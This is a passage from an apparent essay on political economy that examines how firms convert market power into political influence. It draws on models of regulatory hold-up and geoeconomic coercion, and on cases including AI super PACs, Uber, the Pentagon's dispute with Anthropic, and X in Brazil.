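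Firms in a competitive market make little profit, so they have less to offer a policymaker than a dominant firm does. The policymaker therefore has a reason to protect the dominant firm, and protection makes it more dominant. Callander and colleagues find that this Medici circle has a limit, because a firm with too much market power no longer wants the same things as the policymaker.

An example, which is not theirs, shows how this could happen. Suppose a firm would earn 60 if it had to compete and 100 with government protection. It would pay up to 40 for that protection. If it becomes so dominant that it would earn 95 without protection, it will pay at most 5. A policymaker who wants the firm's support would therefore prefer that it not become so dominant.

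Callander and colleagues show that this can make the market less efficient, both immediately and over time, even though the policymaker now has a reason to keep the firm's rivals alive. The rivals survive only to the extent that they are useful to the policymaker, which is a poor basis for investment.

Politicians may also gain from dominant firms through taxes. Pond and Lee argue in *Antitrust and corporate taxation* (2025) that concentrated markets produce larger profits, which governments can tax. They expect politicians to apply competition policy more leniently to firms that bring in more tax revenue. This is a problem for the standard theory of externalities, which relies on the government to correct the harm, because the government receives part of the proceeds.

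Ducci and Miller, in *Competition and Political Power*, go further and argue that the greater danger may be politicians capturing large firms. They argue that small firms can pool their money in a trade association and lobby as one, so breaking up an industry may not reduce its influence much. But three large firms are easier for a politician to intimidate than a thousand small ones, because frightening three chief executives may be enough.

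This also makes them doubt the usual remedy, antitrust. They argue that regulators who try to limit the political power of large firms may make the problem worse. An official who can block a merger can also ask for a favour in return for allowing it. A Pigouvian charge on mergers would have the same weakness, because the official who set it would have wide discretion and the company would have a strong reason to please that official.

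Ducci and Miller's argument is a good reason to worry about how much discretion antitrust officials have. It is less clearly a reason to allow more mergers, since their own account implies that an economy with fewer, larger firms is easier to capture.

### AI companies in the 2026 midterms

AI companies are a recent test of whether a growing industry can turn money into political power. Several super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, took part in the 2026 midterms on the industry's behalf. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the main donors to the largest network, Leading the Future, included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan,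 2026) reported in July that the super PACs wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them.

The AI super PACs got little for their money. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet of the general election. Gage puts the industry side's spending at $27.9 million, against $44.4 million from groups that wanted more safety rules or were hostile to the industry on populist grounds. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's groups had already changed tactics by late October in response to a backlash from both parties. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

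The Democrats won by a wide margin across the country, so many of the Republican candidates would probably have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but people can care about an issue without changing their vote because of it.

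Zingales also expects companies to do less well in contests like the midterms than in some others. He thinks that rich individuals matter more than corporations in funding campaigns, and that corporations succeed most on specific issues where their opponents are disorganised. By November 2026 AI was a prominent issue, and its critics had more money to spend than its supporters. This suggests that the Medici circle has a limit Zingales does not emphasise, because an industry can become so visible that its attempts to gain influence help its opponents organise.

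Hashim thinks Congress is now much more likely to pass strong AI legislation. If it does so despite the industry's opposition, that would be better evidence against the circle than a few lost elections. But the industry could still win a lot in the details of a bill, which fewer voters pay attention to.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, bears on Ducci and Miller's fear that politicians will capture large firms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic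 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

The courts have disagreed about what the government was doing. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), describes both rulings. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

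If the California court was right about the motive, officials used their power over a supplier to punish it for disagreeing with them. This kind of pressure worries Ducci and Miller, but it did not amount to capture, because Anthropic refused to give way and went to court. A much smaller company might not have been able to afford that. Size may make a firm a more attractive target and also help it resist, so the case doesn't show which effect is stronger.

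Someone who shares Zingales's worries could instead see the same dispute as a private company trying to decide what an elected government may do with its armed forces. His idea of a balance does not settle which side had too much power. People will tend to blame the Pentagon if they think the restrictions were wise, and Anthropic if they think such decisions belong to elected officials.

The designation may also influence other AI developers, who have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms. If some of them accept conditions they would otherwise have rejected, the change will not appear in records of lobbying or campaign spending.

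## Uber and the choice of technologies that voters will not regulate

Zingales mentions Uber as a company whose customers would object if politicians regulated it. Those customers are also voters, so a company with enough of them may be able to influence the law without giving politicians anything.

Mark MacGann led Uber's lobbying in Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 2014 to 2016 and later leaked its internal records. In October 2022 he told the European Parliament that when politicians tried to stop Uber, "we co-opted democracy itself by leveraging consumers' political power". He said that Uber had overwhelmed officials with petitions and had offered to end its illegal UberPOP service if governments changed the law as it wanted. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported his testimony in *‘We co-opted democracy,’ Uber Files whistleblower tells European Parliament*.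 Uber replied that it did not excuse its past and had changed under the chief executive who took over in 2017.

*Disrupting Democracy*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, describes how Uber often launched in a city in breach of the rules as local officials read them, then asked riders to help "save Uber" when officials tried to enforce those rules. Uber could easily reach riders because they had to give an email address to use the app. London's transport authority proposed a five-minute minimum wait between booking and starting a ride, and a ban on showing available cars in the app. Uber's petition against the plans gathered over 100,000 signatures in 24 hours, according to the RSA (2016), a British charity.

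In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit the growth of companies like Uber to 1% a year while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" tab to its app that showed riders the wait times it predicted under the limit (Fortune, 2015). The city dropped the plan but passed a temporary cap in 2018, after Uber had faced public complaints over discrimination and other matters. WRAL judged that Uber had caused many of its own problems.

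Riders' support did not always get Uber what it wanted elsewhere either. Thelen, in *Regulating Uber*, finds that rich countries' responses ranged from welcoming the company to banning it outright. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, find that Uber largely prevailed in the United States, where it often mobilised large numbers of customers and drivers. They also argue that these customers and drivers had no independent power and had to rely on either Uber or its opponents to represent them.

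### A firm that invests before the vote

Uber attracted riders, but it also lobbied and campaigned. In *Market Power Is Power*, Gratton and Lee (2026) ask whether a firm could avoid regulation without lobbying or campaigning.

Their model has a firm and many citizens, who are both its potential customers and the voters who can regulate it. Each citizen buys either the firm's new product or an ordinary one from a competitive market. The firm can choose among several technologies, each of which costs more to use if a rule forbids the firm from harming the public, for example by polluting. Unregulated production harms every citizen equally, including those who buy the ordinary product.

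They act in this order:

1. Voters decide by simple majority whether to pass a rule in advance.
2. The firm chooses a technology and pays to develop it, which it cannot undo.
3. Voters see the technology and vote again. They can keep the rule, repeal it or introduce one.
4. The firm sets its price, and citizens buy.

The firm has an opportunity because voters who pass a rule in the first step cannot commit to keeping it in the third. It does not need to deceive anyone, since everyone knows from the start which technologies are possible.

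In economics, a hold-up problem arises when one side makes an investment it cannot undo and the other side can then change the terms. Gratton and Lee call their version the political hold-up problem. Voters can change the rules once the firm has invested, so the firm chooses an investment that makes a majority want the rules the firm prefers.

### An example with two technologies

The numbers in this example are not Gratton and Lee's. Suppose 60 of every 100 voters buy the firm's product and would find it hard to switch. The firm always charges 1 more than its cost, so it passes on any cost increase in full. Unregulated production harms each voter by 2.

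| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without regulation | 4 | 4.5 |
| Cost with regulation | 5 | 9 |
| Price rise caused by regulation | 1 | 4.5 |
| Harm that regulation prevents | 2 | 2 |
| Customers' vote | For regulation | Against regulation |

If the firm builds A, everyone votes for regulation. If it builds B, regulation would cost each customer more than it saves, so the 60 customers vote against it and outvote the other 40. The firm therefore chooses between A at a cost of 5 and B at a cost of 4.5. With B it can charge 5.5 instead of 6 and keep a few more customers, so it builds B.

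The production cost and the harm then add up to 6.5 for each customer, when 5 was possible. The people who don't buy the product suffer a harm of 2, when they could have suffered none. Passing the rule in advance makes no difference, because the firm builds B anyway and its customers then vote to repeal the rule.

Customers would be better off if voters had no power to regulate. The firm would then build A and produce without restrictions, at a total of 6 including the harm. Gratton and Lee prove more generally that when a firm avoids regulation by giving up the technology that would be cheapest without it, letting the firm set the rule would make the firm and its customers better off and nobody worse off. The result may not hold if the harm grows with output, because cheaper production would then lead to more harm.

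The choice of B is a political externality because it weakens citizens' control over what the firm does to them, even though every citizen can still vote and the government does what the majority wants at the time.

### Pass-through, market share and markup

Gratton and Lee find that a firm's power to avoid regulation depends on three things that economists use to study market power. One is pass-through, the share of a cost increase that the firm adds to its price. If regulating B raised the price by only 1.5 because the firm absorbed the rest of the cost increase, customers would vote for regulation.

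Market share matters because customers vote. If only 40 of the 100 voters bought the product, the other 60 would regulate B and the firm would do better with A. The relevant share is smaller than the firm's market share, because it includes only customers who would still buy if the price were 2 higher. Other customers would rather switch to the ordinary product than put up with the harm.

The third is the markup, the gap between price and cost. A firm needs a large enough profit to afford a technology it chose for political reasons. If competition had driven its price down to its cost, choosing anything but the cheapest technology could put it out of business.

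Economists often measure the markup with the Lerner index, L, which is the markup divided by the price. Gratton and Lee consider the case where a 1% price rise always loses the firm the same percentage of its sales. L is then constant, and the price equals the cost divided by 1 − L. If L is 0.2, regulation has to raise the cost by 1.6 to raise the price by 2. If L is 0.5, it has to raise the cost by only 1. A firm with a higher markup can therefore turn its customers against regulation more easily.

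This link between markup and pass-through depends on how customers respond to prices. In the earlier merger example, the price falls by 1 for each additional unit sold. A monopolist facing that demand passes on only half of any cost increase, however large its markup. It could still deter regulation, but only by choosing a technology that would be much more expensive to regulate, so the paper's title fits some markets better than others.

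A firm whose customers already oppose regulation has less need to offer politicians favours. But Gratton and Lee expect such a firm to spend more on telling voters and politicians about the drawbacks of regulation, as Uber did with its "de Blasio" tab.

### Why a later charge fails too

A Pigouvian charge seems to avoid this problem, because voters can share the money. Suppose harmful production harms each of 100 voters by 2, and they charge the firm 200 if it uses it. Each voter would then receive 2, which exactly makes up for the harm.

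But a firm that has built B earns only 60 from its 60 customers, so it would switch to harmless production rather than pay 200. Its cost would rise to 9, and its price would rise by 4.5. Nobody would receive any money, because there would be no harm to charge for. Customers would be in the same position as under a ban, so they would vote against the charge.

The firm has less power against a charge than against a ban. If it were profitable enough to afford the charge, and would lose many customers by raising its price, it would pay the charge and leave its price the same. Voters would get the money, and a majority would keep the charge. Gratton and Lee find that the firm can still escape the charge by building a technology that really would lead it to switch and raise its price if charged.

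In the banana example, the difficulty was finding the right tax and a government willing to impose it. Here voters know the exact harm, the charge equals that harm, and nobody has bought influence over the government. The charge still fails because voters decide on it after the firm has invested. If they could set it before the firm invests and never repeal it, the firm would build A and produce without harm at a cost of 5. The standard theory of externalities gives the right charge here, but it leaves out the firm's ability to change what voters will later support.

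Leaving the decision to experts does not help if voters can abolish the experts' agency. Gratton and Lee contrast this with an older model by Hans Gersbach and Amihai Glazer, in which firms avoid investing in cleaner production so that a regulator will back down. Tradable pollution permits can solve that problem, but in Gratton and Lee's model voters could repeal the permits.

### Rules that are hard to repeal

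Gratton and Lee's main remedy is to require more than a simple majority to repeal a rule. If repeal takes two thirds of voters, the firm's 60 customers are too few, so the firm builds A. This works if the required majority is larger than the share of voters the firm can turn against the rule and smaller than the share who support the rule at the start, because passing the rule requires the same majority. Constitutional amendments and international treaties often have requirements like this.

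If 75 of the 100 voters were customers, a two-thirds requirement would not stop the firm. The requirement could also make matters worse, because the firm might have to choose an even less efficient technology to get the larger majority it needs for repeal.

Making a rule hard to repeal also makes it hard to correct. In the model, everyone knows the harm and the possible technologies in advance, so voters never discover that a rule was a mistake, but real voters often would, especially with a new technology. The same requirement could also protect a law that prevents regulation. In the example, such a law would leave customers slightly better off than B does, at 6 instead of 6.5, but companies could seek the same protection where it benefits only them.

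Another option is an independent authority that voters cannot easily abolish and whose officials are stricter than voters would later want, much like an independent central bank. One authority could cover many industries and win broad support even if no single rule could. But voters would have little control over its officials, which is more worrying if Ducci and Miller are right that regulators can use their discretion to demand favours.

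Gratton and Lee also want such authorities to oversee the technical standards that industries set for themselves. Several firms might each have too few customers to prevent regulation but enough together. By agreeing on a standard that allows only technology B, they could form what Gratton and Lee call a "political cartel".

If voters have none of these remedies, they may prefer a populist leader who promises to regulate no matter what. A firm could still build B and wait for its customers to vote the leader out, so the promise is more effective if the leader is hard to remove. Gratton and Lee suggest that market power could therefore increase support for leaders with authoritarian tendencies. Nationalising the firm would be another way to commit, but it would expose technological decisions to political failures.

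Greater openness about the available technologies may not help. If voters don't know how much regulation would cost, they may not regulate the firm's most efficient technology for fear that doing so would be expensive. With better information they might regulate it, and the firm might then choose a less efficient technology to avoid regulation.

### What is proved and what is anecdote

Gratton and Lee prove when a firm can avoid regulation, when this leads to a worse technology and when a larger majority can prevent it. Their claim that real firms behave this way rests mostly on anecdotes. MacGann's testimony supports the idea that Uber used its customers' political power deliberately, but it doesn't show that Uber chose a less efficient technology so that its customers would lose more from regulation. Gratton and Lee also quote Aswath Damodaran, a professor at New York University, who said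 Uber's plan was to have enough users who vote to get the rules changed. This was his own interpretation, given in an interview excerpted by NYU Stern (2014).

Uber also relied heavily on persuasion, which the model leaves out. New York's 2018 cap suggests that a large customer base does not protect a company permanently, though Uber's reputation had changed by then, which the model does not account for.

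Gratton and Lee's other example is Apple, which warned that allowing competing app stores on iPhones would make them less secure. They admit it is hard to know whether this is true. Even if it is, Apple may have designed its system that way for ordinary commercial reasons. A convincing test would need to identify the technologies a firm rejected and show that one would have been cheaper or better if regulation had not been a concern.

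### X, Starlink and Brazil's Supreme Court

A firm that provides an essential service might also influence a government by threatening to withdraw it. *From Economic to Political Power* (Khomyanin and Prüfer, 2026) developed a model of such threats after a 2024 dispute between Elon Musk and Brazil's Supreme Court. The court had ordered Musk's social network, X, to restrict accounts it accused of spreading misinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X complied at first, but in April Musk ordered it to restore the accounts. The court fined X and later banned it nationwide for disobeying orders and failing to appoint a legal representative.

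The court also froze the accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to collect X's fines. Starlink said it would not block X until it could use its accounts again, but gave in when it risked losing its licence. Starlink had just over 300,000 users in a country of 212 million people, but some remote communities in the Amazon had no good alternative.

In the model, a government and a firm both provide infrastructure, such as internet access, and the firm can do so more cheaply. The firm's owner also wants to run something that harms the public, such as a platform that spreads misinformation. The government can ban it.

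If they deal with each other only once, the government can ban the platform without risk. The firm still makes a profit from its infrastructure, so it keeps providing it. If they expect to deal with each other indefinitely, the firm may be willing to stop for a while after a ban. It loses profit but keeps its threat believable, which can help it run the platform later. With the costs that Khomyanin and Prüfer use as an example, the government tolerates the platform if

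harm to the government ≤ (1 + γ)² / [2(1 + τ)²]

γ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the government depends on satisfied voters, and τ is the firm's cost relative to the government's. If τ is 0.5, a government with γ of 1 tolerates harm of up to 0.89, while one with γ of 0 tolerates only 0.22. Democracy makes the government easier to threaten in this model because voters who lose the service will blame the government.

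Khomyanin and Prüfer prove that the firm can get its way in one equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. They acknowledge that a repeated game like this has several equilibria, so the proof does not show that the threat will work in practice.

### A spiral that may or may not stop

Khomyanin and Prüfer then suppose that the platform gradually weakens democracy. In each period that it operates, γ falls by γ(1 − γ), so a country at 0.9 falls to 0.81, then 0.66, then 0.43. The fall is largest at 0.5, so the claim that countries with middling democracy erode fastest follows from the formula, which they chose to fit evidence that such countries are less stable. The formula gives no erosion at full democracy, so a country has to begin at least slightly below 1, although they describe the spiral as starting from full democracy.

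As democracy weakens, the government has less to fear from losing the firm's infrastructure, but it also cares less about harm to the public. The outcome depends on which falls faster. Suppose τ is 0.5, the level of democracy γ starts at 0.9, and the government would give the harm a weight of 0.8 under full democracy. If that weight would fall by only half even if democracy disappeared, the government bans the platform when γ reaches 0.66, and the erosion stops. If the weight falls in proportion to γ, the government never bans the platform and democracy disappears. Both cases assume that the government considers only present benefits and harms. A more far-sighted government might ban the platform sooner.

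Khomyanin and Prüfer propose early government funding for independent public media and civil society groups. If public media added 0.16 to γ each period, a country at 0.9 would lose only 0.09 to the platform and recover, while a country at 0.7 would lose 0.21 and keep declining until γ settled near 0.2.

Civil society groups can organise boycotts and lawsuits until the platform costs its owner more than it is worth. In 2020 more than 1,000 companies paused their advertising on Facebook, which led to policy discussions with the company but did not close the platform. In the model, repression of these groups grows as democracy weakens, so they can collapse if the government does not increase its support fast enough. Both remedies therefore depend on government money, which the government may have less reason to provide over time.

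Brazil is a weak illustration of the model's main result. Khomyanin and Prüfer say Brazil met all their conditions for a firm to gain political power, but they acknowledge that Musk never explicitly threatened to withdraw Starlink. Brazil did not tolerate X's defiance, and Starlink gave in. They also describe Google's threat to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a law that made it pay news publishers. Google then reached agreements with the publishers. OpenAI threatened to leave the European Union over its AI Act and then backed down. Those disputes were mainly about business, while the owner in the model has political aims. Khomyanin and Prüfer find almost no examples of companies in traditional industries making such threats for purely political reasons.

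They also point out that the Supreme Court was not the government in their model. A government that needs votes may give way to avoid angering people who could lose their internet service. Judges who do not depend on the next election have less reason to give way, which may help explain why the court could enforce its ban.

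## Firms' choice of foreign suppliers and a country's exposure to pressure

Google was bargaining on its own behalf when it threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia. A government can similarly threaten to stop firms across its economy from trading with a country that refuses its demands. The damage to that country would depend partly on where its own firms have chosen to buy and sell.

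In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman tried to explain how Germany had put economic pressure on its smaller neighbours before the Second World War. In his account, Germany bought large amounts of farm produce from south-eastern Europe, often at better prices than other buyers offered. The exporters gained from each sale, but their countries came to depend on Germany more than it depended on them. Hirschman concluded that small countries should spread their trade among many partners. He also devised an index of trade concentration, and competition authorities now use a version of it to judge mergers.

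The German case may be weaker than Hirschman thought. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, examined archival records of foreign exchange balances from 1938 to 1940 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. Exploitation generally began with military occupation. South-eastern Europe had come to depend on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed. However, these records measure economic exploitation, so Germany may still have gained political influence that they do not show.

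### What a refusal would cost

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, turn Hirschman's idea into a formal model. A dominant country has no legal authority over foreign firms and governments, so they will do as it asks only if refusing would cost them more. Suppose a target earns V while it can trade with the dominant country and V° if it loses access, and complying with a demand costs it T. The target complies when

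V − T ≥ V°

The dominant country can therefore demand at most V − V°, the target's loss from exclusion. Clayton and colleagues measure power by this loss. The demand could be for money, a political concession, or a promise to stop buying from a rival.

A dominant country can increase its power by combining threats. For example, a target that refuses one demand could lose access to both dollars and semiconductors. Combining threats can also help the target. Under China's Belt and Road Initiative, a government that defaults on a Chinese loan may also lose trade with China. That risk makes its promise to repay more believable, so it can borrow more.

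Carrying out a threat usually harms the country that made it, so the target may not believe the threat. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) suggest in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that a dominant country may carry out such a threat anyway to protect its reputation with other targets. One of their examples of a threat not to sell is the Biden administration's plan to restrict exports of advanced AI technology according to how closely a country was aligned with the United States. They do not estimate how much power the plan would have created.

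### Why firms rely too much on one supplier

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, ask how a country becomes dependent. Their main example is payment systems, which are more useful to each bank when more banks use them.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that every bank in a country can use a foreign payment system or a home one. A bank earns 10 with the foreign system. With the home system it earns 3 if no other bank uses it and 9 if they all do. Each bank chooses the foreign system because it earns more that way whatever the others do. But then nobody uses the home system, so a bank that lost access to the foreign one would earn only 3. The government that controls the foreign system can therefore demand up to 7 from each bank by threatening to cut off its access. If all the banks had used the home system, each would have kept 9.

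A bank that foresaw this could not solve the problem alone, because switching to the home system by itself would earn it 3, which is no better than giving in. Each bank that uses the foreign system slightly worsens every other bank's fallback and does not bear that loss itself. This is a political externality because it gives a foreign government influence over the whole country.

The dominant country has reason to encourage this dependence, either by requiring foreign firms to use less of their home alternative or by selling to them cheaply. In standard trade theory, a large exporter should tax its exports, since this raises their price on world markets. Clayton and colleagues argue that a country like China may do better by subsidising its manufactured exports, because low prices discourage other countries from building up their own industries. Foreign firms buy the cheaper goods to save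 money and don't take this effect into account.

### The anti-coercion tax

The home government can change its firms' choices by taxing or subsidising what they buy. In the model it does this first, before the dominant country makes its demands. It knows that the dominant country will take everything above the fallback, so it sets taxes to make the fallback as good as possible. With the notation slightly simplified, the best tax satisfies

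τ · dx°/dτ = −[ΣdΠ°/dz + (du/dz)/W′] · dz/dτ − X° · dP/dτ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **τ** is the tax on an input, or a subsidy if it is negative. **x°** is what firms would buy if they refused the demands and lost access, so the left side is the cost of distorting those purchases.
- **z** is the total use of an input by all firms. **ΣdΠ°/dz** is the effect of greater use on the profits that the country's firms would earn after refusing.
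- **(du/dz)/W′** is the value of other effects on citizens, such as greater national security. Dividing by W′, the benefit of one more unit of income, converts it into money.
- **dz/dτ** is how much the tax changes total use. It includes firms' effects on one another and any change in what the dominant country later demands.
- **X°** is what the country would export if its firms refused, with imports counted as negative. **dP/dτ** is the effect of the tax on prices, so the last term measures whether the country would trade on better or worse terms.

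In the example, more use of the home system raises the profits banks would earn without the foreign system. A tax on the home system would reduce that use, so the formula gives a subsidy instead.

This resembles a Pigouvian charge, except that the government looks at the profits firms would earn after a refusal that may never happen. A regulator who taxes pesticide, by contrast, looks at the harm to fishermen in the economy as it is.

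Dependence alone does not justify a tax. If prices are fixed and firms have no effect on one another, the right side of the formula and the best tax are both zero. The dominant country still takes all the gains from trade, but the home government cannot improve the fallback by changing what firms buy. A sector with large economies of scale is a better candidate for support than one that just imports a lot.

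### Pressing firms instead of their government

If the United States wants to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling advanced chip-making machines to China, it can press the company or ask the Dutch government to ban the sales. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this choice and finds that a dominant country may prefer to press firms, because each firm ignores part of the harm that giving in does to its own country.

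Another example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each firm in one industry earns 5 from American inputs and can also use Chinese network equipment, which earns it 10 if the whole industry uses it and 4 otherwise. Each firm in a second industry of the same size earns 2 from American inputs. The United States threatens to withhold its inputs unless the first industry gives up the Chinese equipment.

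If a firm expects the others to give in, it earns 4 by keeping the equipment and 5 by keeping the American inputs, so it gives in too. A government would compare the outcomes for the whole country. If it refused, both industries would lose their American inputs, but the equipment would still earn 10. If it complied, the American inputs would earn 7. So it would refuse a demand that firms deciding individually would accept.

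The firms in this example give in only because they expect one another to do so. If each firm expected the others to refuse, it could earn 10 by refusing too. A trade association that coordinated a refusal might therefore protect them even if the government did nothing.

Pressing the government works better when the dominant country has little power over the firms it wants to influence. If the first industry needed no American inputs, the United States couldn't threaten it directly. But if the second industry earned 12 from American inputs, their government would rather make the first industry give up its equipment than lose the 12. According to Clayton and colleagues, a dominant country is more likely to press the government when the activity it wants to stop harms it more, and more likely to press firms when they gain more from using the same equipment.

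The model assumes that the home government does nothing in advance to protect its firms and that it can fully control them. A government that expected pressure on its firms might subsidise the equipment or forbid them to comply, but Clayton and colleagues leave this to later work.

### How much a small alternative is worth

The loss from exclusion grows very quickly as a supplier gets close to controlling the whole market. Let ω be the share of a country's imports of some input that the dominant country controls, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier with another. If the dominant country withdraws, the cost of the imported input is multiplied by

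(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

The table is an illustration with σ set at 5, not an estimate for a real industry.

| Share lost | Increase in cost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 78% |

The effect is much larger when suppliers are hard to replace. Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.78 for financial services. At that value, losing 90% of the market multiplies the cost by about 19, and losing 80% multiplies it by about 8. A firm would probably turn to home suppliers long before paying such prices, and Clayton and colleagues' full measure of power allows for this.

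Their simplest measure, from *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, is

power = β/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω))

Ω is the share of a country's total spending that the dominant country could cut off, and β measures how much output rises when a firm uses more inputs. If the dominant country's share falls from 90% to 80%, it loses 30% of its power by this measure. In absolute terms, this loss is nearly four times as large as the loss from a fall from 50% to 40%.

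A rival that started from zero and gained those ten percentage points would gain only about 15% as much power as the dominant country lost. A country can therefore become much safer by buying a small part of what it needs from a second supplier, without becoming very dependent on that supplier. The formula gives some support to Western managers' "China + 1" rule of keeping at least one alternative to a Chinese supplier.

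### American finance and Chinese goods

International financial markets were inactive when Hirschman was writing, as the economist Barry Eichengreen points out in an article on interest.co.nz. They are now an important source of American power. Clayton and colleagues use trade and production data from 2019 to estimate how much firms in different countries would lose if the United States or China cut them off. Nearly all of China's power comes from goods, though finance also contributes to its power over Singapore. Finance contributes much more to American power, even though most countries spend little on it.

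The estimates also cover a coalition of the United States and allies that include the euro area, Japan and Britain. This coalition often controls more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that a country imports. It therefore has much more power than the United States alone, and more of that power comes from finance. The charts of estimated losses use scales that run to 15% for the United States, 40% for its coalition and 8% for China.

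These are losses of profit, so national income would fall by a smaller percentage. Clayton and colleagues set β at 0.8, which in a simple version of the model makes profits a fifth of national income. A 10% loss of profits would then reduce income by about 2%.

The paper's formula can also help a government decide where to diversify. Suppose the American coalition supplies 90% of a country's imported finance and 30% of its other imports. A simplified version of the formula, with the paper's elasticities, implies that moving a dollar of spending away from coalition finance reduces the coalition's power about 45 times as much as moving a dollar away from its other exports.

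That figure depends heavily on how hard it is to replace a financial supplier, which economists find difficult to measure. The estimates also group products broadly, so they may miss China's control of particular minerals. And they leave out indirect dependence, such as reliance on Chinese parts in goods bought from Vietnam.

### When every country protects itself

A tax that protects one country can harm others. In the banking example, the home government would do best to ban the foreign system, since each of its banks would then earn 9 instead of 3. But each could have earned 10 with the foreign system if nobody had used it for coercion, so the ban wastes 1 per bank. The foreign government also loses the 7 it could have taken.

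In the basic model of *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, the best subsidy for the home system is ξ/(1 + ξ) of its price, where ξ measures how much more useful the system becomes as more banks use it. If ξ is 0.25 for both systems, the best policies are as follows:

| Who sets the policy | Foreign system | Home system |
|---|---|---|
| One planner for the whole world | 20% subsidy | 20% subsidy |
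| Separate governments that expect no coercion | No tax or subsidy | 20% subsidy |
| Separate governments that expect coercion | Complete ban | 20% subsidy |

The home subsidy is the same in each case, because it corrects an ordinary externality among the country's own banks. Only the policy towards the foreign system changes. Even without coercion, separate governments subsidise the foreign system too little, because much of the benefit would go to banks in other countries.

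Each ban also makes the global system less useful to the countries that remain, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". An earlier version of the paper (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) describes early signs. Russia built its own financial messaging system after the 2014 sanctions, and China has been developing a system for cross-border payments. Both were still poor substitutes for the global system.

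The extreme result of a complete ban comes from the basic model's assumptions. In practice, a government could get much of the protection from a small alternative supplier and keep most of its trade. The global system would still lose some customers, but far fewer than under a ban.

The dominant country can also reduce the problem by limiting its own demands. If it could bind itself to take only 0.5 from each bank in the example, the banks would keep 9.5 and their government would have no reason to ban the foreign system. Both countries would gain, as long as the home government believed the promise. This is another commitment problem, because once the banks depend on the foreign system, the dominant country could take much more. Clayton and colleagues suggest that organisations such as the IMF and the World Trade Organization may help make such promises credible. They also think the United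 States under Donald Trump and China under Xi Jinping may have become less committed to the old rules.

### Whether the home government can correct the harm

Of the cases so far, this one fits Pigou's theory best. The model measures power as an economic loss, so the harm and the tax are in the same units. The home government is not a party to the deal between its firms and their foreign supplier, and in the model it can tax those firms however dependent they become. The Chilean legislature was in a much worse position to limit landlords' control of votes, because that control had helped elect some of its members.

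The potential loss is the most that a dominant country could demand, but the country may get much less because of factors the model leaves out. In *Comment* (2026), the political economist Jeffry Frieden argues that a threat works only if it changes the political pressures on the target's government. If the army is blocking a concession, a threat that hurts exporters may achieve nothing. Two threats that would cause the same economic loss can therefore have very different political effects. Clayton and colleagues accept that the field still needs credible causal evidence on what economic threats achieve.

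The national security term in the tax formula is also hard to estimate. A government can work out roughly what its banks would lose without access to dollars, but sovereignty has no market price. Frieden points out that groups within a country define national security differently, and that a government's behaviour doesn't reveal how much it values security, because it may be acting strategically.

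Firms' choices may also influence the home government. Frieden describes how, as an international network grows, the domestic groups that use it gain economic and political power, which they then use to help keep their government in the network. Banks that profit from a foreign payment system, for example, would have a reason to oppose a tax on it and more money to spend on opposing it.

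## How the division of work shapes what voters understand

Bonomi argues in *The Division of Understanding* that when firms decide how to divide up work, they also affect how well voters can judge policies that span several fields. For example, a government that taxes its banks for relying on a foreign payment system needs voters who can tell whether the protection is worth the cost. Those voters would have to combine some knowledge of banking, trade and national security, and few jobs teach all three.

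Adam Smith had a similar worry in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Early in the book he praised the division of labour, partly because people who concentrate on one thing are more likely to find easier ways to do it (Liberty Fund, *Liberty Matters*, 2026). Later he warned that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations never has to think his way out of a difficulty, and so loses the habit of thinking. Smith called such a man "altogether incapable of judging" the great interests of his country (quoted on the blog Adam Smith's Lost Legacy, 2011).

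Specialists in Bonomi's model know as much as other people, but about fewer subjects. The model does not require narrow work to make anyone less intelligent.

### What people learn at a port

Suppose running a port takes knowledge of three fields: customs, terminal operations and inland transport. Specialists work in one field each. Coordinators deal with the connections between fields, for example when a customs delay keeps a ship at its berth and a train leaves without its cargo. This leaves the specialists with narrower jobs, which take less time.

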